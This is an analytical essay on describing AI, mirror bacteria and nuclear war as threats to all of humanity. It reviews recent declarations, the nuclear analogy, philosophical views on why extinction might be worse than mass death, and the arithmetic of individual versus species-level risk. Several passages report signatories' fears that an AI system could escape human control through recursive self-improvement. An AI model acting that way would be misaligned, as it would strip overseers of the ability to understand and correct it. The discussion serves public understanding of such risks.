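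| Rome Declaration, July 2026 | Present and future generations | Mainly AI making nuclear war more likely | No estimate | A treaty, an AI slowdown and nuclear disarmament | Over a dozen Nobel laureates, with other participants |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | People in general | Automated AI research outruns human control | Automation "could be close" | US support for tools to pace development | More than 1,300 employees of AI companies |

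Four declarations from 2023 to the Rome meeting concern AI, and only the first and shortest contains the word "extinction". The Statement on Superintelligence mentions no harms. Its press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists several, starting with economic displacement and ending with "even the possibility of human extinction". As the demands grew stronger and the coalitions broader, the organisers relied less on the claim that everyone might die. A trade unionist or a pastor can support a ban on superintelligence because of jobs or the family, without having any view about extinction.

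The Pro-Human AI Declaration presents the danger to humanity mostly as the replacement of people by machines at work, in companionship and in decision-making. One principle comes close to Bostrom's idea of existential risk, since it forbids AI development that would "irreversibly limit our agency over our future". But the Declaration uses "humanity" in a narrower sense than Bostrom does. It rejects legal personhood for AI and opposes designing systems that would deserve it. Some philosophers would count it as a success if artificial minds carried on everything valuable about human life, but for the Declaration this would still be the outcome it was meant to prevent.

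### How the harm would happen

The 2023 statement does not describe any of the stages by which AI would cause extinction, from the first damage to the death of the last survivor. This helps it gather signatures, because someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a pathogen can sign alongside someone who fears that an AI system will escape human control. It also makes the signatures weaker evidence, because several hundred names would show that many experts are worried but not how many believe in any one route to extinction.

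The employees' letter of July 2026 says that AI companies may soon automate AI research, so that AI systems build better AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement. The signatories see a risk that development then "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Even if he is right, loss of control is only one stage of an argument for extinction, which must also explain how an uncontrolled system would harm people and how the harm could reach all of them.

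The Rome Declaration gives more detail, but much of it concerns nuclear war. AI in nuclear systems leaves people little time for judgement in a crisis, or replaces their judgement. Mass job losses sharpen economic competition between nuclear-armed states, while cyber attacks can damage strategic infrastructure. False information destroys the trust that governments need to verify each other's restraint. All four would make nuclear war more likely but no more lethal. Whether such a war could kill everyone would depend on soot, famine and what happened to the survivors, however the war began.

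Of the technologies in this section, mirror life has the most complete explanation of how it could threaten all of humanity. Many biological molecules are left- or right-handed, like gloves. Proteins in known organisms consist of left-handed building blocks, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune defences often recognise microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss it, and the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to infect or digest it. It could feed on nutrients that have no handedness. If it escaped from a laboratory, it might spread through soil and water and infect many species, including crops and people, and even people in remote places might not escape it.

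None of this establishes that mirror bacteria would do so. They might find too little food, or grow too slowly inside a host to cause disease. But biologists can investigate these questions one at a time with ordinary cells and mirror-image molecules. The authors did not ask their colleagues to stop work on such molecules, some of which could become drugs. They thought building a mirror bacterium would take at least a decade. Their request is narrow enough for a funding agency to carry out.

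Neither superintelligence nor mirror bacteria exist. In 1955 the signatories could point to a bomb that had gone off and to fishermen who had fallen ill. People who warn about these newer risks have no such case, and the first clear one might be the disaster itself. They must argue from theory and from weaker systems, which makes it harder to check their claim that everyone is exposed.

A technology that nobody has built is easier to forgo than one that already exists. Anders argued that humanity could never unlearn how to make the bomb, but no government yet has superintelligence or a mirror bacterium to give up. A ban adopted before either is built would not require anyone to dismantle an arsenal or trust a rival to do so. This advantage is smaller for AI than for mirror life, because companies earn money from each step towards more capable systems and may not recognise beforehand which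 step will produce superintelligence.

### Signatories who build the technology

In 2023 the heads of three leading AI companies signed a warning about their own industry, and in 2026 their employees did so in much greater numbers. By contrast, none of the eleven people who signed the Manifesto in 1955 was making hydrogen bombs. The AI statements also name their experts, which the Manifesto did not, and some of those named are among the people best placed to know what the next systems can do.

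This testimony deserves some weight, though less than the job titles suggest. Knowing how to train an AI system does not make someone an expert on whether a hazard could kill eight billion people. The executives also have mixed motives. A warning can invite regulation that hurts their companies, which makes it more credible. But it can also make their products sound powerful, and rules drafted with the leading companies' help may burden smaller rivals more. The employees' letter is stronger evidence on one point, that many people inside the companies expect automated AI research soon, because staff have access to unreleased systems that outsiders lack.

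Chief executives such as Altman and Amodei could also act on their own warnings by stopping the training of a model, whereas Bertrand Russell and Einstein had no bombs to give up in 1955. In February 2026, Stuart Russell offered an explanation for why they don't. He said in The Straits Times' *AI ‘arms race’ risks human extinction, warns top computing expert* that each of the main chief executives "wants to disarm", but that investors would fire anyone who did it alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likewise reports that the companies increasingly agree they may need to slow down, but that none of them can risk going first.

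Bertrand Russell compared the Cold War blocs to duellists in a similar position and wanted neutral states to step in. The AI employees turned instead to the US government, which is hardly neutral in a competition between American and Chinese companies. The state lawmakers directed the request back to the companies, saying that coordinated pacing is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe and that companies should start at once. But according to the employees' letter, quoted in Fortune (2026), the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". If the employees are right, the companies could sign the lawmakers' framework and still have no reliable way to tell whether a competitor was keeping to it.

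This complicates the third claim of species framing, a shared interest in acting. The companies' leaders say they share the interest, and many of their staff agree, but they disagree, or at least hesitate, about who should accept a disadvantage first. Amodei's essay separates what Anthropic will do alone from what requires agreement. Letting evaluators in burdens Anthropic but does not put it far behind, and the company promised to do this alone. Slowing down alone might put it far behind, so the essay leaves that to agreement among companies and countries.

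### "Every human being on earth"

Stuart Russell made his remark about investors in an interview at an AI summit in New Delhi, where he also said that governments were allowing private companies "to essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". According to the report of the interview, he also warned of a risk to humanity and said world leaders had a duty to save the species. Both wordings describe the same possible event, but a listener could object to different things in each.

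"Every human being" refers to people now alive as individuals, each of whom could complain that a company is putting a gun to their head without asking. That complaint does not depend on future generations, whereas the word "extinction" brings in the loss claim. Russell's image also assigns responsibility, since somebody is holding the revolver, while the 2023 sentence refers to a risk "from AI" without saying who is responsible. A weakness of the image is that a revolver with one bullet suggests a one-in-six chance, though Russell gave no number.

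Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026) concerns the individual in another way. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) describes it as dedicated to safeguarding the human person in the age of AI. Clarke summarises its aim as a global effort to regulate AI so that it protects human dignity and promotes a just peace. OCTAI's *Oxford Oath and open letter text* has the same emphasis, and its signatories commit themselves to the dignity of "every natural human person". On this view, a technology can wrong one person without killing anybody, for example when it is used to treat a worker as a replaceable part.

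Dignity is a poor measure of how bad a catastrophe would be, because each person has it equally and it does not add up across people in an obvious way. But it covers harms that describing a risk as a threat to the whole species leaves out. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly met in the spirit of the encyclical, and its declaration combines both concerns. It calls for respect for human rights and ends with the statement that "our survival and the survival of future generations are at stake". When the participants presented the declaration, Cardinal Baldassare Reina spoke of decisions on which "the survival of humanity depends", as quoted in Catholic Culture's *Nobel laureates, Catholic prelates adopt Rome Declaration* (2026).

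The word "humanity" can also refer to a smaller group. When the Statement on Superintelligence appeared, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute said that nobody developing such systems had "been asking humanity if this is OK", and added, "We did". The institute had polled Americans, of whom 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and 5% supported the existing lack of regulation. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded from this that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", apparently by counting everyone outside the 5%.

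### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Most of these appeals draw on nuclear history. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that people needed to have the conversations that nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb was created. In Rome, Karen Hallberg, the secretary general of Pugwash, said that humanity stood at "another historic crossroads", according to Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026).

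*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. These works usually justify the comparison by four similarities: both technologies came out of scientific breakthroughs, could transform society, have peaceful as well as dangerous uses, and give states a strategic advantage. Many also argue that nuclear weapons are the best precedent for the scale of harm AI could cause. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) argues that the two technologies resemble each other in their consequences, which could be irreversible and global, rather than in how they work.

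The differences are large, and most of them make AI harder to control:

- A bomb needs rare materials and large plants, which inspectors can look for. AI is software, and anyone who obtains a trained system's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) can copy them.
- Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. A state that gives up warheads still has electricity, but a state that gave up AI would give up much more than a weapon.
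- Governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. Private companies lead AI development, and they can change their products in weeks.
- After Hiroshima, nobody had to argue that the bomb worked. Experts still disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is.

The last difference matters most when a risk is described as a threat to all of humanity. The scientists of 1955 had to persuade people that a weapon known to destroy cities could destroy everyone. Someone who warns about superintelligence has to establish both that such a system is possible and that it would be lethal. Mentioning nuclear war in the same sentence doesn't establish either point, because Hiroshima is evidence only of what nuclear weapons can do.

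Some researchers think the nuclear comparison still works for AI hardware. Advanced AI depends on specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, so a government could try to control the chips as it controls uranium. Hatz reports that one analyst argues verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear arms, provided that inspectors focus on hardware and engineers develop the methods early. Hatz also reports that others who favour controlling chips concede that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that releasing a trained model's weights has no close nuclear equivalent.

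Hatz defends the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons without denying their differences. She finds that scholars use it to borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn what fails, and make ambitious proposals thinkable. One study she reviews examines Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project. Since secrets leaked even from Los Alamos, an AI company should not expect to keep a lead long enough to leave safety work until the last minute. Another study finds that between 1944 and 1951 influential people seriously considered handing the bomb to an international body. Their plans failed, but people who propose international control of AI today can still cite them as a precedent.

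This is a good defence of the research, but it makes the analogy hard to refute, because a nuclear policy counts as a lesson whether or not it would work for AI. The scholars also have space to explain which policies would work and which would not, but a one-sentence statement doesn't. There, the comparison mainly serves to show readers how seriously to take the danger, and that use depends most on AI and nuclear war being alike. Hatz also repeats the caution from the literature that there has been only one nuclear age, and nobody can rerun it to see whether a different policy would have prevented the arms race.

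The term "arms race" is a disputed part of the comparison. Stuart Russell uses it for AI companies, and the Rome Declaration calls for "disarming the next arms race". Hatz finds that scholars tend to reject the term for AI as a whole because most of the competition is over a general technology, though they see a possible arms race in military AI. One model she reviews combines an arms race with a race for patents. In that model, spending on safety can increase the danger by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner, and the race is especially dangerous when competitors are close. If AI companies behave like the competitors in that model, more safety research alone would not solve the problem their employees describe.

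The analogy does not always lead to cooperation either. In 2025 Hendrycks and his co-authors adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Under this plan, each power could attack the computing facilities of a rival that sought dominance through superintelligence, and the threat would deter such attempts. The Russell-Einstein signatories asked readers to stop thinking about which side would win, whereas deterrence is based on the assumption that the sides will keep thinking about it and is meant to make the attempt too risky.

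## Philosophical arguments on what is lost if the species ends

The signatories of the 1955 Manifesto thought the death of everyone would be far worse than the death of nearly everyone, but gave little argument for this. Philosophers have since offered several arguments, and some have concluded that extinction is no worse than the deaths it involves. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. The main difference seems to be that other people will outlive them, and it is not obvious why that matters so much.

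### Peace, 99% and 100%

At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compares three outcomes:

- peace
- a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population
- a nuclear war that kills 100%

Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before it, but it is less clear which step is larger. Parfit expected most people to choose the step from peace to 99%, an assumption that psychologists have since tested. He thought the step from 99% to 100% was "very much greater".

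His reason is that most of human history may still be to come. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If this possible history were compressed into a day, everything so far would take up a fraction of a second. A war that killed everyone would prevent all future history, whereas one that killed 99% of people today would leave about 80 million survivors, who could rebuild, so most of that history could still happen.

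For this argument to work, the planet must remain habitable, the survivors must recover, their descendants must last a long time, and the future they create must be worth having. If the last 1% would die out within a few decades anyway, killing them too would deprive 80 million people of the rest of their lives, which is terrible but much less so than the nearly eight billion deaths already counted.

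Parfit thought two very different groups would agree with him about how bad extinction would be. Classical utilitarians would regret the lost happiness. Others think the sum of happiness has little value and care more about science, art and progress towards a just world, which the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods". They would regret extinction because the highest achievements in these areas probably lie in the future. Parfit's example was non-religious ethics, which he said many people had studied systematically only since about 1960.

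The philosopher Émile Torres separates the badness of going extinct from the badness of being extinct. Going extinct is the process, including any suffering and early death, and being extinct is the condition afterwards, when there are no people. On a graph of how bad a catastrophe is against the share of people it kills, the line rises with the number of deaths. If only going extinct is bad, the line levels off at 100%. If being extinct is bad too, the line jumps there, and on Parfit's view the jump is far larger than the whole rise before it. A few philosophers think the line falls at 100%, because they consider a world without people better.

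Torres adds that going extinct could cause a kind of despair that other catastrophes do not, because people could no longer comfort each other by saying it isn't the end of the world. So someone who sees nothing bad in being extinct can still think the last 1% of deaths would be worse than the 1% before it.

### The happiness of future people

Total utilitarians judge outcomes by adding up the lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives. Preventing a good life from beginning reduces the total, just as cutting one short does. If humanity would otherwise have a long future and people's lives would be good, the lives prevented by extinction would vastly outnumber the people a war could kill.

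Total utilitarianism gives the human species no special standing. Greaves explains why its supporters might still care more about human extinction than about the loss of another species. They have reasons to expect a great deal of welfare from humans. Humans have a greater capacity for well-being than most animals, they have developed technology that allows large populations and high living standards, and only they have a realistic prospect of settling beyond the Earth. A total utilitarian would mind the end of *Homo sapiens* much less if another species offered the same prospects.

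The usual objection to judging outcomes by total wellbeing is that adding people can raise the total, as improving lives can. A large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would then be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion and thought it a reason to reject the theory. One response is that extra people add value only up to a limit in each period. This avoids the Repugnant Conclusion but preserves the gap in value between losing 99% of people and losing everyone, because extinction leaves every later century with no people, which is below any such limit.

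Parfit objected to a version of this response in which good lives add value only up to a limit, but there is no limit to the badness of lives so full of suffering that they are not worth living. He imagined an enormous, flourishing population in which one person in every ten billion has such a life. On this view, the outcome would be worse than nobody existing if all these people lived in the same century, but very good if they were spread over many centuries. Parfit could not believe that timing made such a difference, and he finished the book without finding a theory that satisfied him.

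The comparison of the two wars still holds despite this failure, since people who care about ideal goods can reach the same answer without adding up happiness. But the utilitarian argument also depends on how good future lives would be. Greaves notes that people who give strong priority to reducing suffering over increasing happiness are less likely to think extinction bad. Some also argue that humans harm animals so much that early extinction would raise total welfare. A total utilitarian who accepted this would have to welcome human extinction, though not necessarily the process that led to it.

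### The unborn

In *The Fate of the Earth*, Jonathan Schell distinguished killing people who are alive from preventing future people from being born. A nuclear war could do both, and he worried that readers overwhelmed by billions of deaths would overlook the loss of future generations. A war that killed 99% of people would also prevent many births, but the survivors could still have descendants, whereas if the last 1% died too, nobody else would ever be born.

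It is hard to say who suffers this loss. People who are never born do not exist, so extinction deprives them of nothing. Schell acknowledged this difficulty and replied that although people who never exist cannot regret it, people who do exist can be glad that they do. Some philosophers similarly argue that existence can be good for someone without being better for them than never existing. On this view, a life of 80 good years is a greater benefit than one of 60, although neither can be compared with the person's welfare in a world where they never exist.

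This reply explains how creating people could benefit them, but not why anyone should do so. Few people think a couple who decide not to have a child have failed anyone. Schell also made an argument that did not depend on benefits to the unborn. Borrowing an idea from Hannah Arendt, he argued that extinction would also destroy the common world that each generation inherits and passes on.

### Person-affecting views

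On a strict person-affecting view, a loss matters only if it is a loss to someone, so the absence of future generations does not count. With today's population, a war that killed 99% of people would kill about 7.92 billion, and one that killed everyone would kill 80 million more. On this view, most people are right to believe, as Parfit said they do, that the difference between peace and 99% killed is greater than the difference between 99% and 100%. The philosopher Jan Narveson, who combined a person-affecting view with utilitarianism, concluded that people have no duty to keep the species going.

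Parfit's non-identity problem makes this view hard to accept. Suppose a government chooses an energy policy that is cheap now but could cause a disaster in several centuries. The policy changes how people live and whom they meet, so over time different people are born than under a safer policy. If the disaster kills thousands of people whose lives were good until then, the safer policy would not have been better for them, because they would never have existed. On the strict view, the risky policy makes nobody worse off, yet it seems clearly wrong.

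He found this so disturbing that he thought it should, if possible, be hidden from officials deciding whether to use more nuclear energy. They would be more likely to make the right decision if they falsely believed that the policy was against its victims' interests.

A defender of a person-affecting view can add the principle that it is bad if the people who live are worse off than the people who would have lived instead. This principle counts against the risky policy without making extinction a further loss, because it applies only when both futures contain people. But the defender then has to accept that an outcome can be bad without being worse for anyone, and must explain why a future without people can't be bad in the same way. Parfit thought the solution had to be a principle about both the quality and the number of lives.

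### Humanity as something to preserve

Johann Frick argued in 2017 that humanity has *final value*, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and compared it with natural wonders and great works of art. Mogensen groups this argument with G. A. Cohen's work on conserving valuable things that already exist. Someone can want humanity to continue without wanting as many people as possible, just as a person who loves a cathedral wants it to remain standing but need not want a thousand more.

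On Frick's account, humanity would survive a war that killed 99% of people, and the deaths of the last 1% would destroy something that the earlier deaths did not. This does not establish that the further loss would be worse than the 7.92 billion earlier deaths. Total utilitarians can hold that the loss grows with the expected number of future people, but those who think humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake, have to judge how much its survival matters compared with other things.

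James Fanciullo argues in *Why prevent human extinction?* that values beyond the goodness of future lives can conflict with future people's welfare. If humanity's survival is valuable in itself, there is a reason to prolong it even if future people would live badly. A defender of such values can reply that this reason need not be decisive, just as someone may value an old ship for its own sake and still refuse to risk a crew's lives to keep it afloat.

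In *'Humanity'* (2024), the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns asks what people value when they value humanity. She doubts that most people, when pressed, would define it simply as all living humans. They seem to mean something more like a corporate body, separate from its members, and some definitions already include the reasons for valuing it. Frick does not settle what the survival of humanity requires. If it requires only reason, art and moral life, artificial minds or a different biological species might preserve it. If it requires *Homo sapiens*, Frick's supporters need to explain why biological descent matters so much. Some vagueness is tolerable, since people value the English language without knowing how much it could change and still be English.

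In *Unfinished Business* (2023), Jonathan Knutzen develops a different argument, which he credits to Jonathan Bennett, that extinction any time soon would be unfortunate because humanity would leave important business undone. On this view, the last 1% of deaths would be especially bad, because even a small group of survivors could continue the work. The view also seems to give people less reason to continue once the work is finished, unless they find more. People can also dispute what counts as important, and critics question whether the values in such accounts are widely shared.

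### Why the living need later generations

Samuel Scheffler asks how people's lives would change if they knew no one would come after them. In his doomsday scenario, you live to a normal age but know that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. In his infertility scenario, no more children are born but nobody dies early. Scheffler thinks many activities would lose their point for people. A cancer researcher, for example, might give up if a cure was unlikely to arrive while there were still patients to treat.

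Samuel Scheffler concludes that, in one specific sense, the survival of the human race matters more to people than their own survival. Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* quotes him as saying that humanity's imminent disappearance poses "a far greater threat to our ability to treat other things as mattering". He doesn't deny that people are terrified of dying or that self-interest is powerful.

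The loss in this argument falls mainly on people who are still alive, so in Torres's terms it is a loss from going extinct. Survivors of a war that killed 99% of people might still hope to pass their projects on, but they would lose that hope if they knew that the last 1% would soon die too. If a war killed everyone without warning, nobody would have time to become discouraged. Scheffler also argues that to value something is partly to want it to last, and that much of what people value, from friendship to jokes, would end with the species, whether or not anyone had warning.

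Trisel (2004) argues in *Human extinction and the value of our efforts* that it is a great exaggeration to call life meaningless without future generations, because people can judge their efforts by reasonable standards that do not require lasting results. By such standards, a nurse who relieves a patient's pain has done something worthwhile even if the species ends the next day.

Scheffler's supporters can reply that his claim is about what people would be able to care about, not what deserves their care. The claim is then partly a psychological prediction, and a reader's reaction to an imagined asteroid is weak evidence for it.

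### Does it matter when humanity ends?

In *On becoming extinct*, Lenman (2002) argues that from an impersonal standpoint it does not matter when humanity disappears. He thinks people can reasonably want successors, but for local and personal reasons. Other considerations can outweigh that wish, since it would be wrong to bring many people into the world knowing that they would suffer. On this account, a war that kills everyone, rather than 99% of people, adds the loss of the remaining people's lives and whatever hopes they had for successors. Trisel finds the impersonal part of the argument convincing.

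A critic might object that although everyone dies eventually, it matters very much whether a person dies at 30 or at 80. Lenman could reply that a short history is not bad for the species in the way an early death is bad for a person, because the species is not a subject with a life of its own. This reply succeeds only if an outcome must be bad for someone in order to be bad, and total utilitarians deny that.

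The philosopher Toby Handfield also thinks that the strongest reasons to prolong the species are partial and come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. There may be impartial reasons too, but he expects these to eventually favour ending the species sooner. The people alive then could face a tragic conflict between their duties to those close to them and an impartial duty to let humanity end, or even to end it.

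Finneron-Burns bases her account of why causing extinction would be wrong on contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. She argues that killing everyone would be gravely wrong because each person has strong grounds to reject a principle that allows it. People who never come to exist have no such grounds, so their absence does not add to the wrong. Although Frick thinks humanity has final value, he agrees that preventing possible people from being born is not what makes extinction wrong.

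In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek challenge Frick and Finneron-Burns's shared assumption that merely possible people cannot be harmed by not existing and so have no claim to be created. If they did have such claims, anyone who caused extinction would have to answer to an enormous number of possible people. A contractualist can reply that people owe justification only to those who exist or will exist. Finneron-Burns's argument also allows that extinction could be a loss even if it wrongs nobody, because the argument concerns wrongness, not how good an outcome is.

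### Extinction by choice

In the earlier case, everyone freely stops having children. If machines look after the last people, who live well, regret nothing and die peacefully in old age, any loss must come from humanity no longer existing.

The South African philosopher David Benatar would consider human extinction an improvement. He argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. He concludes that each new life harms the person who lives it. Critics object that, by this reasoning, it would be better not to start even a wonderful life that included one headache. Benatar accepts that conclusion, and says the asymmetry between pain and pleasure explains why people recognise a duty not to create a miserable child but no duty to create a happy one. He distinguishes a "dying-extinction", in which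 people stop having children, from a "killing-extinction", which he rejects.

| Account | Does voluntary extinction involve a loss? | Does the species itself matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Yes, if future lives would have been good on balance | No, other beings with equally good lives would do |
| Ideal goods or unfinished business | Yes, the achievements still to come | Only if nobody else could continue the work |
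| Schell | Yes, the unborn and the common world | Yes, as a chain of generations |
| Frick | Yes, humanity itself | Yes, though what counts as humanity is unsettled |
| Scheffler | Possibly, if people still value things they want to last | Partly, because people need successors |
| Strict person-affecting view | No | No |
| Lenman | Not from an impersonal standpoint | No |
| Finneron-Burns | Nobody is wronged, which leaves open whether there is a loss | No |
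| Benatar | No, the empty world is better | No |

Total utilitarians and Frick can agree that this peaceful extinction is a great loss, but for different reasons. Total utilitarians care about the loss of a very large number of individual lives, and the species matters to them because those lives depend on it, whereas Frick is concerned with humanity itself.

Sidgwick saw nothing wrong with individual celibacy, but in *The Methods of Ethics* he accepted the utilitarian judgment that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes." Parfit cites Sidgwick on the destruction of mankind, although nobody kills anyone in Sidgwick's example. If the future would have been long and happy, total utilitarians must rank extinction through childlessness almost as low as a war that kills everyone, because both lose the same future, and that loss outweighs eight billion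 early deaths. Many people would take this as a reason to reject the theory. Its defenders can reply that an outcome may be terrible even if no particular couple is to blame.

Scheffler's answer is uncertain because the example assumes that nobody regrets the choice. If he is right about how much people rely on having successors, this assumption may be unrealistic. Some might happily choose childlessness and later find that teaching or research no longer seemed worthwhile. A real last generation would also have no younger people to grow food or care for the sick. Because of such hardships, Benatar suggests that a few births might be justified so that the population could shrink in stages.

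Frick can accept that everyone has a right to remain childless and still think that something of great value would be lost if humanity ended. He then has to weigh that value against people's freedom to decide whether to have children. Total utilitarians face a harder version of this problem, because they see the loss as so large that forcing some people to have children, if nothing else would work, could seem a small harm by comparison. They can answer that compulsion would cause misery and probably lead to a worse future, but then their objection to compulsion depends on its consequences.

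## The arithmetic of individual risk and species-level risk

Individual risk is the probability that a given person dies from a hazard in a stated period. Species-level risk is the probability that the hazard ends the human species in that period. If a hazard can end the species only by killing everyone, a short equation connects them:

individual risk = species-level risk + chance that you die but the species survives

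Species-level risk can't exceed anyone's individual risk, even that of the safest person on Earth, because extinction would kill that person too. If a sudden event kills everyone with probability *p* and otherwise kills nobody, each person's risk from it is exactly *p*. Heart disease, by contrast, is one of the most likely causes of your death but poses no risk to the species. This reasoning fails if people stop having children, because the species then ends without the hazard killing anyone.

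Adding up everyone's individual risk of death gives the expected number of deaths, which is the average across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The sum is the same whether people would die separately or together, so expected deaths alone don't determine how likely extinction is.

### Separate deaths and common causes

Suppose each of the world's 8.2 billion people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year. The expected number of deaths is 8.2 million. If the deaths are independent, as deaths from falling downstairs roughly are, the actual number will be very close to that. The standard deviation is the square root of 8.2 billion × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 2,900, so a total more than 10,000 away from 8.2 million would be very surprising. The probability that everyone dies is 0.001 raised to the power of 8.2 billion, which is a decimal point followed by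 more than 24 billion zeros and then a 1.

Now suppose that everyone's risk comes from a single pathogen. There is a 999 in 1,000 chance that it never escapes from the laboratory and nobody dies, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that it escapes and kills all 8.2 billion people. Each person's risk is still 1 in 1,000 and the expected number of deaths is still 8.2 million, although the actual number will be either zero or 8.2 billion. The species-level risk has risen from practically zero to 1 in 1,000.

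The pathogen is a common-cause hazard, one that strikes many or all people together if it strikes at all. Most large hazards lie somewhere between the pathogen and the stairs. A correlation between 0 and 1 measures how closely deaths go together, and in a population this large even a tiny correlation matters. A correlation of one in a million raises the standard deviation from 2,900 to about 260,000, because it slightly links each person's death to those of 8.2 billion others. But a hazard that always spares one large, self-sufficient island could have a correlation close to 1 and still pose no risk to the species, so estimating species-level risk requires knowing whether the hazard reaches the last survivors.

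Many calculations don't need to distinguish between separate deaths and everyone dying at once. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares the benefits of scientific progress with the danger that future technology will enable biological catastrophes. It represents this danger as *d*, an additional chance of dying each year for people everywhere, with 0.1% as an example. If *U* is the value of a life, a year of science creates an expected loss of *dU* for a child and 2*dU* for a parent who cares about one child and one grandchild. At some break-even value of *d*, the parent is indifferent between having another year of science and not having it. This calculation is the same whether 0.1% means millions of separate deaths every year or a 1 in 1,000 chance that everyone dies.

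### Half of humanity or all of it

Two hazards can also rank in opposite orders by individual risk and by species-level risk. Suppose hazard A has a 10% chance of killing half of humanity, hazard B has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and a government can remove only one of them.

| Hazard | Individual risk | Expected deaths | Species-level risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 each, independent | 0.1% | 8.2 million | Practically zero |
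| 1 in 1,000 each, common cause | 0.1% | 8.2 million | 0.1% |
| A: 10% chance of killing half | 5% | 410 million | Zero, if the survivors recover |
| B: 1% chance of killing all | 1% | 82 million | 1% |

You are five times as likely to die from A as from B. If the government wants to protect people alive now, it should remove A, which accounts for 328 million more expected deaths than B.

B can be the larger loss only if the government also counts people who would have lived later. If A leads to no loss of future lives and extinction would lead to the loss of *F* of them, B's expected loss rises by 0.01 × *F* lives. That increase exceeds 328 million only if *F* is greater than 32.8 billion, which is four times the present population, or around 250 years of births at roughly today's rate of 130 million a year. Someone who expects humanity to last another thousand years at that rate, and counts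 a future life as equal to a present one, should remove B. On a strict person-affecting view, no number of future lives would make B the larger loss.

Assuming that A prevents no future lives understates its harm, since many of the 4.1 billion people it might kill would have had children. Because A is ten times as likely as B, each future life lost to A raises the break-even figure by ten. If A also prevented 4 billion births, B would be worse only if extinction prevented more than 72.8 billion future lives.

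### Societal risk and Keeney's result

Engineers and safety regulators faced a smaller version of this problem long before philosophers wrote about existential risk. A chemical plant might pose a very small risk to each neighbour but still be able to kill a thousand of them in one night. Engineers use the term societal risk for the likelihood of events that kill at least a given number of people. They plot it on an F-N curve, with the number of deaths, N, on the horizontal axis and the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people, F, on the vertical axis, usually both on logarithmic scales. Adding up F for every whole number N from 1 upwards gives the expected number of deaths per year.

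Falls that kill 8.2 million people a year, one at a time, would produce a curve that starts at 8.2 million for N = 1 and drops to zero at N = 2. The pathogen would produce a flat line at 0.001 from N = 1 to N = 8.2 billion. The heights of each curve add up to 8.2 million expected deaths a year, but only the pathogen's line extends to N = 8.2 billion, where its height is the species-level risk.

A regulator can draw a limit on the same chart. If the tolerable frequency falls tenfold whenever deaths rise tenfold, the regulator is treating one accident with a hundred deaths much like a hundred accidents with one death each. Dutch guidelines for hazardous installations are stricter and lower the frequency a hundredfold for each tenfold rise in deaths. They allow an accident with ten or more deaths once in 100,000 years at a given site, and one with a hundred or more deaths once in 10 million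 years. Extended to 8.2 billion deaths, the same line would allow one extinction in about 7 × 10²² years, several trillion times the age of the universe. The line was not meant to extend that far, and no developer of a powerful technology could prove that they had met such a limit.

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that people's wish to avoid large accidents conflicts with their wish to share risk equally. Suppose Anna has a 20% chance of dying at work and Ben has none. Their manager reorganises the work so that each has an independent 10% chance. The expected number of deaths stays at 0.2, but the chance that both die rises from zero to 1%, and the chance that neither dies rises from 80% to 81%.

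If a decision-maker judges options only by the number of deaths and always prefers to equalise independent risks, they must also prefer a gamble that could kill many people to the certain death of a smaller number, when the expected number of deaths is the same. Someone who wants to avoid catastrophes has the opposite preference. A regulator can escape the contradiction by treating fairness as a separate good, but must then decide how much additional risk of catastrophe to accept for the sake of fairness.

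A hazard that kills either everyone or no one exposes each person to the same risk, but this is also the worst arrangement for the survival of the species. A refuge for 10,000 people would make the risk from the pathogen less equal, because its residents would be safer than everybody else, and people might reasonably ask who gets a place. The refuge would save only ten lives on average (10,000 × 0.001), but if its residents could survive and rebuild, it would remove almost all of the species-level risk.

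### The value of a statistical life

Governments have to decide how much to spend on crash barriers and clean air, so they put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to reduce their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $11.8 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life is then $11.8 million. The US Department of Transportation used this as its main figure for 2021, within a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

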